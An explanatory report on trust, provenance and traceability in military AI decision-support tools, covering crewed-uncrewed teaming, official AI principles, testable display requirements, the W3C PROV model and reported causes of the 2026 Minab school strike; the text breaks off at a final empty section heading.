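# Trust and traceability in military AI decision support for crewed and uncrewed systems

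## What the tools do and what an operator has to judge

A decision-support tool is software that combines or interprets information and offers an assessment or a recommendation, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces have used such tools since the 1970s. The early ones mostly collated information for jobs like assigning military housing or planning officer manpower (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023, *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*). In the 2000s, designers turned to tools that recommended a course of action, and machine learning has since led to tools that can also carry one out. When a tool only makes a recommendation, the person who has to act on it is the operator, who may be a pilot, a drone controller, a sensor operator or a staff officer.

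Newer tools get much of their input from uncrewed vehicles. In crewed-uncrewed teaming (manned-unmanned teaming in older texts), crewed platforms and uncrewed vehicles work on one task and share data or control. The crew can see places it has not reached, but it also receives conclusions that nobody on board can confirm by looking. Provenance is the record of which sources, processing steps and people produced a piece of information, and when. It can partly make up for the crew's inability to look for itself by giving the operator traceability, the ability to follow an output back to its origin. Confidence, a stated measure of how likely an output is to be right or how far off it may be, also helps, because even a well-documented source can be wrong.

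### How crewed and uncrewed platforms share information

The simplest arrangement is a helicopter crew watching video from a drone. Some crews can also steer the drone or its camera, and NATO grades the degree of access in levels of interoperability. The helicopter can be very far from the drone. *Accelerating Drone Dominance with Rapid Test and Evaluation* (Barnett, 2026) describes a US Army proof of concept in which an Apache attack helicopter in a hangar in Alabama took control of a Gray Eagle drone that had taken off from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The exercise ended with a missile shot at a laser-marked target. The helicopter can also launch the drone. In an experiment on 26 February 2026, an Apache launched a smaller uncrewed aircraft, the Altius 700. *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort* (Daniels, 2026) presents this as a way to extend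 the reach of the Army's reconnaissance.

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is a semi-autonomous jet that flies alongside a crewed one. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A, a CCA built by the company Anduril. The pilot gave high-level directives, which software aboard the drone interpreted and executed (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or the details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The test is therefore evidence that a pilot can send commands to the drone, but it provides little evidence of the quality of the information the drone sends back. Two CCA designs are in production, and Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, expects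 them to enter service around the end of the decade.

A headquarters combines feeds from crewed and uncrewed platforms. NATO uses a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. This version reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It has security accreditation for classified networks, and *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes its director as saying that the accreditation covers both exercises and missions. Rozouvan's earlier article, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, lists feeds from uncrewed aircraft among the data that the alliance plans to share through the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that US Central Command's deployment drew on 179 separate data sources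 in 2024.

There is a good argument for that breadth. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a conference that AI applied to a single system misses the whole picture, according to AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. But each added source gives the operator one more thing to check.

### From sensor to recommendation

In a hypothetical case, three platforms from three nations report on one small boat that may be armed. The crew of nation A's helicopter reports an armed boat, and nation B's uncrewed aircraft sends a report of the same. Nation C's uncrewed surface vessel sends a third report, which is a copy of B's.

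B's report starts with a camera on the aircraft, which produces a stream of images. Software searches each image for anything that stands out from the water, marks that part of the image and labels it, in this case as "armed boat". This is detection, and it produces a contact, which the NATO glossary, *AAP-06(2019)* (2019), defines as a discrete object that electronic, acoustic or visual sensors have picked up. In Maven, according to CSIS, the detected object appears in the video inside a yellow box.

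A detection covers a single moment, so software has to link successive detections into a track to show where the boat is heading. A track is a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. B's aircraft can then transmit the track without the images.

The next step is fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate. The tool has to determine whether the reports from A, B and C concern the same boat, and then what they support when taken together. If C's copy arrives with no record of its origin, the tool will treat it as independent evidence and count two observations as three, an error called double counting.

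The fused track goes into the picture the operator sees, and the tool may attach a recommendation. In the Maven demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a target the software has detected, looks at nearby strike assets and compares the options by measures such as time to strike. For the small boat, the recommendation might only be to send the helicopter in for a closer look.

Each step discards information. Images become a label and a position, positions become a track, three reports become one symbol, and the symbol becomes a line in a list of options. A mistake in the original label carries through to the end because none of the later steps checks it against the image.

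### Trackers, image classifiers and language models

Three quite different kinds of software do this work, and they go wrong in different ways.

A tracker uses its last estimate of a boat's position and speed to predict where the boat should be now. If a new detection is close enough to the prediction to belong to the same boat, the tracker combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. When no new detection arrives, the uncertainty grows. The tracker therefore routinely estimates its own error. It typically fails by swapping the tracks of two boats that pass close together or by continuing a track after the boat has turned away.

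An image classifier learns from many pictures that people have labeled. Training adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. In *Trust in AI*, a Royal United Services Institute study, Balis and O’Neill (2022) contrast learned systems with rule-based ones. Rules offer precision and an explanation, while learned systems can find patterns in incomplete data where no clear rule exists. They add that the techniques are often combined, as they are here. The classifier attaches a score to each label, such as a number between zero and one. The score looks like a probability, but an operator can read it as one only if testing has shown that it is calibrated, meaning that labels scored at 90% are right nine times in ten. Some objects may also be absent from the training pictures, and the classifier may well label a fishing rod on a mount, seen in bad light, as a weapon.

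Language models are used last, to summarise reports for a staff. The evidence that NATO's system uses them is thin. UkrMilitary's *U.S. Expands Use of Palantir’s Maven Smart System in Defense* (2025), from a minor news site, lists large language models and automated analysis of drone video among the system's components. A language model in this role works only from text and has no sensor to measure the boat. It can change "possibly armed" to "armed", or describe B's report and C's copy as two sources that agree, and the sentence will be as fluent as a correct one.

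The operator sees a boat as one symbol with one description, but its position may come from a tracker with a well-understood error and its label from a classifier that nobody has tested over water at dusk. It seems quite possible for the same output to locate the boat very accurately but be unreliable about whether it carries a weapon.

### Why the operator cannot simply look

The operator of a crewed platform often can't check a doubtful report directly, as a lookout can with binoculars, partly because the sensor is elsewhere. In the Army test, the Apache crew's drone was in another state. *Apache Crew Rescue Highlights Need For AI In Combat* (Altman, 2026) describes troops using AI to manage networks of uncrewed systems across thousands of miles of water, too far for anyone to fly over and check.

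The link to the sensor is also limited. Live video needs far more capacity than a label and a position, so when the connection weakens, the operator tends to lose the picture before the label. Developers also build drones to keep working without a connection. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports a US Navy test in which personnel shared a mission plan with an uncrewed aircraft and watched it carry out the instructions. It also mentions separate software that lets drones fly where communication with the pilot is compromised. This is useful in a war with heavy jamming, but it means that a drone may collect and interpret images for some time before anyone can review them.

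Operators also have little time. Koch (2024), in *Information Fusion for Defence*, describes military decision cycles accelerating until forces must run them at "machine speed". A pilot also has to fly the aircraft and may have several drones to supervise. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

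Cropsey's remedy is a simple interface, which he compares to a phone, complex inside but intuitive to use. The comparison is right about workload, but errors on a military display can be harder to notice. A phone's owner can see at once that an application has failed to open, whereas a wrong label on a distant boat looks exactly like a right one. If the display hides its sources to save the pilot effort, it also removes the pilot's means of noticing the error.

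Finally, the vehicle may belong to an ally. A Boeing official says in Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S* that the technology would let American and Australian fighter pilots hand a single MQ-28, an Australian uncrewed jet, back and forth. *Boeing’s MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026) reports that the MQ-28 flew with several types of crewed aircraft at the exercise Valiant Shield in June 2026, which Boeing calls the first use of a CCA in a multinational joint operational exercise. In Europe, the US Air Force is preparing to work with a wide mix of allied designs, according to Newdick's *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (2026).

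Common interfaces solve only part of the resulting problem. The U.S. Army's interoperability profiles for drones cover data links, control messages and sensor data formats, and the Army releases the specifications only to recipients eligible for export-controlled technical material. A shared format lets one nation's helicopter crew read a report from another nation's drone, but the crew may still have no way to find out how often the drone's classifier mistakes a fishing boat for an armed one.

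### Trust and trustworthiness

An operator who cannot check a tool's output has to decide how far to trust it. The standard account of that decision is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, which describes the helicopter crew's position well.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trustworthiness is how well the tool actually performs, and reliance is what the person does with it. The three can easily diverge. For example, a pilot may distrust a label but follow it for lack of time, or trust a tool but never use it because switching it on takes too much effort.

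In this account, trust should match the tool's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the tool can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. In decision support, over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong or missing what it fails to report, and automation bias is the tendency to do this. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right. Efforts to raise operators' trust would therefore be a mistake wherever the tool's capability does not justify more trust.

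Lee and See also use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability, but theirs describes a person's attitude, while a classifier's calibration describes its scores. Beyond a match on average, they say trust should have good resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust, and should be specific to the function and the moment. An operator with one general opinion of the system will misjudge some of what it reports about the small boat, perhaps by doubting the boat's position too much or accepting too readily that it is armed.

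In Lee and See's scheme, three kinds of information can support this discriminating trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits their intent. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

Balis and O'Neill report that some critics think people cannot properly trust software, since it has no intentions and cannot betray anyone. Balis and O'Neill use a weaker definition of trust, positive expectations about performance with no assumption about motive, which is enough for an operator judging a track. More importantly, they disagree with a purely technical view, arguing that reliable software does not secure trust by itself because people must also trust the inputs, the process and the organisation around the tool. That seems clearly right for an ally's drone, since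 nation A's crew is judging nation B's engineers and procedures along with the image.

The review is also dated, drawing on autopilots, process plants and laboratory tasks from before modern image classifiers. Lee and See warn that findings from one culture may need verifying in another, which is a problem for a coalition of three nations. However, the distinction between attitude and performance does not depend on those experiments and applies readily to the newer tools.

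### Where from, how sure, how old

To keep trust in line with the tool's capability from one output to the next, the operator needs information about each output. At a minimum, the operator must be able to tell where the output came from, what level of confidence the tool assigns to it, and how old it is.

In the boat example, "where from" has to identify the sensor that made the observation, not just the platform that sent the report. Nation C's vessel transmitted the third report, but naming it as the source would mislead an operator about who saw the boat. "How sure" has to specify which claim the confidence applies to. High confidence in a boat's position doesn't support the claim that the boat is armed, and a single figure beside the symbol would conflate the two.

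The age of an observation is easy to neglect. *AAP-06(2019)* describes combat information as "frequently perishable data" and uses the term "contact lost" for a target that has temporarily disappeared although its track stays open. A symbol can thus keep moving across the map with no current observation behind it. The time of the observation matters, and a copy can easily disguise it. C's report on the boat arrives last, but the observation in it is exactly as old as B's. An operator who sees only the arrival times can mistake C's report for the latest sighting, from a third witness, when it adds neither a new witness nor a later sighting.

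## Turning official rules into requirements that can be checked

NATO, the United States and the United Kingdom have each adopted principles under which people should be able to understand military AI and trace its results. These principles do not specify which operator must know what about an output, or how quickly. A programme that buys a decision-support tool therefore has to set out those details in its own requirements so that testers have something to measure.

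### What the official texts contain

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO words them as a commitment for the AI applications that it and its members develop or consider for deployment, so they apply to decision support as well as weapons. Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the principle on explainability and traceability, under which applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The principle does not define the key word, "appropriately". The revised 2024 strategy refers to the same six principles, and NATO has a review board to help allies put them into practice.

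The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under the traceability principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This principle mostly concerns the system's design, so engineers could document the boat classifier thoroughly and an operator might still not know who saw the boat. A 2021 memo added six "Responsible AI" tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

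Britain's version comes closer to what an operator needs. One of the five principles the Ministry of Defence published in 2022 is about understanding. It covers a system's outputs as well as the system itself, and makes the means of understanding them an explicit part of the design. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes JSP 936 as setting more detailed policy directives across Defence.

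The most exact rules on sources and uncertainty come from US intelligence, and they cover written analysis in general. The 2015 text of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206 requires analysts to cite the sources behind a product they distribute and describe whatever affects the quality of those sources. ICD 203, from the same year, ties words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence, and bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. An analyst might therefore write that the small boat is likely armed, and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because both sightings were distant. Military displays often use "confidence" to mean likelihood, so a programme that borrows from ICD 203 has to specify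 which one it means.

### Who has to comply, and for which tools

| Text | Force | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment by NATO and its members | Yes |
| US ethical principles (2020) and Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Department of Defense policy, issued by memo | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding on all Department of Defense bodies | Only as part of a weapon system |
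| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Mandatory policy within the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| ICD 203 and ICD 206 (2015) | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Only where the output is an analytic product |

All of these rules apply to governments and their staff. The company that builds the tool is bound by its contract, so a principle that isn't written into the contract probably won't affect the display.

The scope of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the hardest to determine. The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with a crew on board or a remote operator. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes software that identifies potential targets and cues them to an operator, so it plausibly covers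 a fusion tool built into an armed helicopter. It does not seem to cover the same tool on a headquarters screen with no weapon attached.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is in the wrong place. The directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS says people still apply this functional definition to the drone or the munition, although the software that fuses feeds and assigns targets increasingly makes the choice. CSIS would extend the definition to that software. A tool that only recommends a closer look at a boat would probably still fall outside it, because the tool doesn't engage anything. CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This wording doesn't quite match the extended definition, and it might include the tool.

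The directive may soon change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates it to November 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have been public by early December 2026.

NSPM-11 requires agencies across the US national security establishment to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not list traceability or explainability. Controllability comes closest, since the White House defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It is hard to correct the label a system has given a boat without knowing where the label came from, so a programme could reasonably derive a traceability requirement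 from the memorandum, but the memorandum does not require one. Agencies must also bring their existing policies into line with it, so anyone who cites ICD 203 or ICD 206 in a contract should confirm which edition is in force.

There is some evidence on how far the weaker US texts shape real projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports 378 AI use cases in the department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the GAO's survey of officials from ten of these projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use. The sample was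 small and some projects were at an early stage, so the proportions mean little. But the finding about requirements is relevant here, because a tenet becomes a contractual duty only if it is included in a project's requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction".

The department has written a stricter rule for software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. An auditor can check whether that record exists. The rule covers only AI that helps to write software, so it does not help an operator looking at a track.

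### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in January 2026 to speed up development. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for it in a speech that month, quoted by KJZZ, saying that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were unacceptable, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His reasoning seems to be that if an adversary fields good tools first, the losses could exceed those from the errors of an imperfect tool fielded early.

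The strategy seems to have changed priorities more than the texts. In October the GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's approach and its means of implementing the ethical principles. But the office in charge of it is weak. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan were incomplete in April. The strategy is not the only cause, since the department's working council on Responsible AI had already stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025.

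Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says NSPM-11 continues the same shift from governance first to adoption first. In the more hostile *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC says the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. That complaint is serious but has little bearing on what an operator sees.

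Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports testimony to Congress that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, concedes to advocates of speed that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight and also use AI targeting at machine speed. He concludes that they should redesign oversight, and that allies should agree which judgements stay with people before they fully integrate the systems. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in Military Times, sees little trade-off between responsible AI and operationally effective AI because he thinks they should be the same thing.

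An incident from the spring of 2026 partly supports the critics. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays a CNN report that a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it as one. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was ready when a closer review showed how the analyst had produced the report, and officials called off the operation.

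The account, which is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources, shows a failure of traceability with large consequences, but it doesn't show that the January strategy caused the error. The standard format removed the signs that would have made a reader cautious, much as a map symbol does for the small boat. Speed made less difference than one might expect, since the officials had time to prepare an operation and could have used some of it to check the source.

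### From a principle to a requirement

A testable requirement specifies the decision, the time available for it, the error that matters, what the operator must see, and the pass mark. These are best settled in that order, because the decision determines the time available, and the two together determine which errors the operator could still catch.

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" specifies none of these. A supplier could offer a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier. An engineer might find this useful, but the operator would still not know that nation C's report was a copy of nation B's. Two competent testers could watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether the system had passed.

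"The display shall show the source of each report" is better, because an inspector can check it. But a supplier could meet it by putting the source three menus down, on a page operators have no time to open. It would also permit a display that lists C's vessel as the source, even though that vessel only passed the report on.

For the boat, suppose that a staff officer of nation A has one minute to decide whether to send the helicopter in for a closer look. The helicopter crew's sighting is 40 seconds old and the observation from B's aircraft is three minutes old. C's copy of B's report arrived 20 seconds ago. The error that matters is to take the copy for a third witness and the latest sighting, because the officer would then be too sure that the boat is armed and too sure of where it is. To avoid that error, the officer must see which observations are independent and when each sensor made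 them. The requirement could then read:

*Within 10 seconds of selecting a track, the operator can name every independent source and the age of the newest observation, in at least 90% of cases.*

The right answer is two sources, the helicopter and B's aircraft, with the newest observation 40 seconds old. If an officer answers "three sources, 20 seconds", both the officer and the display have failed. The 10-second figure is a judgement that leaves 50 seconds for the rest of the decision. A programme should derive its own figure from how long the real task takes.

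If C's report is always a copy, an officer can pass the test by answering "two" every time without reading the display. The test therefore needs some cases in which C's vessel saw the boat with its own camera, so that the right answer is three. These cases also catch the opposite error, dismissing an independent report as a duplicate.

The pass mark also determines how many cases the test needs. An operator-and-display combination that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 35%, of getting ten out of ten cases right, so ten successes are weak evidence. For 29 cases the chance falls to 0.9²⁹, just under 5%. A run of 29 correct answers is therefore reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the true rate is above 90%. Allowing one failure raises the number of cases needed to 46. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which they are not if one officer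 answers all of them, so the design of a full trial has to account for this.

Hegseth's objection to slow committees applies much less to a test like this. At 10 seconds each, 29 cases take about five minutes to answer, although preparing realistic cases and finding enough officers will take longer. Agreeing on the 90% figure will probably be harder, since someone has to accept that up to one officer in ten may miscount the witnesses.

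A supplier could fairly object that it controls the display but not the officer, who may be tired or badly trained. Balis and O’Neill argue that operators need training and experience in how to trust a tool. The contract can therefore specify who takes the test and how much training they have had. It can also hold the supplier to a narrower requirement that it can meet on its own, such as grouping every copy under the original observation and showing the time of that observation on the first screen.

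Passing the test would show that officers know where the reports came from. They could still make a poor decision or accept a wrong label from two independent sources, so the programme needs separate requirements for the tool's confidence and for the quality of the decision. The officer will also fail the test if C's copy arrives with no record of its origin, however good the display is, because the display cannot create that record.

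## Recording where each piece of information came from

A display can show the source of a report only if an earlier system recorded that source. For B's sighting of the boat, the record has to begin on B's aircraft when the camera takes the image, and every system that later copies, fuses or rewords the report has to add its own entry. If one system drops the record, the next usually can't rebuild it, because a copy without a history looks just like an original report.

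In *Provenance Capture and Use*, a guide from the American research organisation MITRE, Allen, Seligman and colleagues (2010) found few commercial tools and no established practice for recording where information came from, although MITRE's sponsors widely recognised the need. Three years later the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for such records, called PROV. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, PROV consists of twelve documents, four of them formal W3C Recommendations, and is deliberately not tied to any one field. A military programme can use PROV to structure its records but must still decide what to record.

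### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* defines a data model that builds provenance records from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as an image or a report. An activity, such as running a classifier on an image, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is responsible for an entity or an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

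PROV defines relations between these elements. An activity uses one entity and generates another, and the new entity derives from the old one. PROV attributes an entity to the agent responsible for it and associates an activity with the agent that carried it out. One agent can also act on behalf of another, as the software on a drone acts on behalf of the nation that flies it. The records form a graph of points joined by arrows, which lead from each result back to whatever it came from.

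PROV also defines quotation, a narrower kind of derivation in which an entity repeats all or part of another. It lets a system group provenance records into a bundle, which is itself an entity with its own provenance. Nation A can therefore record who supplied the history of B's report, which will matter if that history turns out to be wrong.

### The boat as a graph

Suppose nation A's staff officer selects the boat's track at 18:10:00. The helicopter crew saw the boat at 18:09:20, B's camera recorded it at 18:07:00, and C's copy arrived at 18:09:40.

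B's part of the graph starts with the image, an entity that the camera generated at 18:07:00. A detection activity used the image and generated B's report of an armed boat. The report derives from the image. The agents are B's classifier and aircraft, both acting on behalf of nation B.

A relay activity aboard C's vessel used B's report to generate C's report. C's report therefore derives from B's, and C could mark it more exactly as a quotation. C is responsible for passing the report on, but the graph contains no image or sensor of C's. The crew's sighting generated A's report. The fusion activity used all three reports to generate the track on the officer's screen.

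To count the observations behind the track, software follows the derivations back from it until there are none left. The path through A's report ends at the crew's sighting. The path through B's report ends at the image from 18:07:00, and C's report leads to the same image by way of B's. The track is therefore based on three reports but only two observations, the newest of them 40 seconds old. This is the correct answer to the test given to the officer earlier.

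Separate observations can still share a fault. If C's vessel had filmed the boat with its own camera but used the same classifier as B, the paths would end at two different images, but both labels could be wrong for the same reason. The graph would at least show the classifier as a common agent, so the fusion tool could give the second label less weight when calculating confidence. The method also depends on C's system recording that its report came from B. Without that link, the graph will show three observations and nothing in it will look wrong.

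### The least a record needs

PROV lets its users decide the details of each entry. For the boat, the record sent with C's report must include at least the following.

| Field | Entry for C's report | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera on B's aircraft | Taking the relay for a witness |
| Platform | B's uncrewed aircraft; relayed by C's surface vessel | Asking the wrong platform for another look |
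| Owner | Nation B | Asking nation C about a classifier it does not run |
| Time observed | 18:07:00 | Treating an old sighting as a new one |
| Time received | 18:09:40 | Overlooking a slow link |
| Processing step | Detection by B; relay by C without changes | Looking for an error in the wrong place |
| Software and model version | B's boat classifier, version 4.2 | Missing other reports from the same faulty version |
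| Human edits | None | Mistaking a person's judgement for a sensor's output |

The observation also needs a unique identifier that every copy keeps, since two boats may be close together and two cameras may record them in the same second. Each processing step should record the identifier of its input.

Human edits are probably the easiest entries to lose. If an analyst in nation B changes "possibly armed" to "armed", the system tends to keep only the new wording. The record should keep both versions, with the analyst's role, the time and the reason. Nation A's officer would then know that the certainty came from a person who had looked at the same distant image, although that person may well have been right.

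### Provenance in the IMPACT prototype

US Navy researchers added PROV recording to IMPACT, a prototype that lets one operator control many uncrewed vehicles, most of them simulated. The operator calls a "play", such as watching over a ship, and the software proposes vehicles and routes. IMPACT's modules exchange messages through a central hub. Without changing the modules, the researchers attached a service that monitored the hub and converted messages of interest into PROV records while the system ran.

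A service that records the messages between modules is an attractive way to add provenance to an existing system, because nobody has to rewrite the modules. But it doesn't record anything that isn't sent between modules, such as an image that a module discards before sending a label, or something an operator learns by voice radio.

An allied version of the prototype used the records to explain unexpected events. *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which a drone is shadowing a suspected hostile vessel and another vehicle abruptly leaves its own task. When the operator asks why, the software traces the records back from that event. The drone was about to leave communications range, so a policy checker raised an alert. A plan monitor responded by requesting a communications relay, a task manager called the play for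 one, and the system reassigned the other vehicle, which was doing only background work.

Templates then turn this chain into a narrated explanation, which can include maps and video. The software removes the parts the operator doesn't need and keeps the rest connected so that the shorter version still makes sense. It needs no prior description of how the modules depend on one another, which is useful when modules change often, because a hand-written explanation would soon be out of date.

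The records also link each piece of information forward to everything that depends on it. The Navy researchers described a mission that starts with a report of hostile forces. If the report proves false, the system can use the links to identify the vehicles sent out because of it and alert the operator to release them. An investigator could later use the same links to trace the false report to its source. In the boat example, if B's analyst decides that the weapon is a fishing rod, the correction should reach C's copy, the fused track and any recommendation to send the helicopter.

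The researchers got the software to record plays, route changes and the communications relay, and to build the explanation of the relay automatically. IMPACT is therefore good evidence that a control system can record provenance while it runs. The researchers only suggested using the records to predict which plans would fail, reassign vehicles more efficiently and search for root causes. Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues expect their method to extend to arbitrarily complex situations, but their example involves one reassigned vehicle. They report no trial with operators, so this work does not show whether such explanations help operators make better decisions.

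### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

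The cause is much less certain than the strike itself. The Pentagon has not released its investigation and says the incident is still under review, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that the work had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. Most of what the public knows about the error comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

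In their account, US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football field the year after. An analyst reportedly noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but no one updated the database.

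The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. If this is right, a reviewer who traced the target entry back through MIDB would have had no chance of finding the note. A forward link from the analyst's note to every entry that described the same building would have been more useful, with an alert to whoever was responsible for those entries.

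The number of articles makes the 2019 note look better supported than it is. The New Indian Express and The Free Press Journal both credit Bloomberg, and The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times, whose account closely resembles Bloomberg's. These articles seem to repeat one or two sets of interviews, just as C copied B's report. The note is plausible and nobody appears to have denied it, but it comes from unnamed officials.

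The reported dates also conflict. The Free Press Journal repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, when the walls and the football field were already there. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising them. These two errors need different remedies, and recording when each image was taken would show which one occurred.

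The accounts disagree most about AI's role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They say the compound was probably on a target list that people compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In this view, human analysts missed visible changes and public information, including a business listing, that an automated search might have found. A CNN report relayed by Air Force Times likewise traces the coordinates to outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

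The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation put more weight on AI and speed. US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Palantir's Maven system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding faults in that data, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the error. The officials also blamed staff cuts. According to The New Indian Express, the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site.

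These explanations are compatible. The wrong entry was older than the AI system and could have misled a slow, entirely human process too. But the fast process left less time to find the error, and staff who expected the software to check the data had less reason to check it themselves. Albergotti is probably right that a search of current images and public listings could have found the school. That supports giving a tool this task explicitly, as Palantir has reportedly done since the strike, but it doesn't show that Maven had the task in February.

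The New Indian Express also reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If each reviewer relied on the same database entry, their approvals amounted to one piece of evidence. A record of what each reviewer had examined would have shown whether they did.

### When a language model writes the summary

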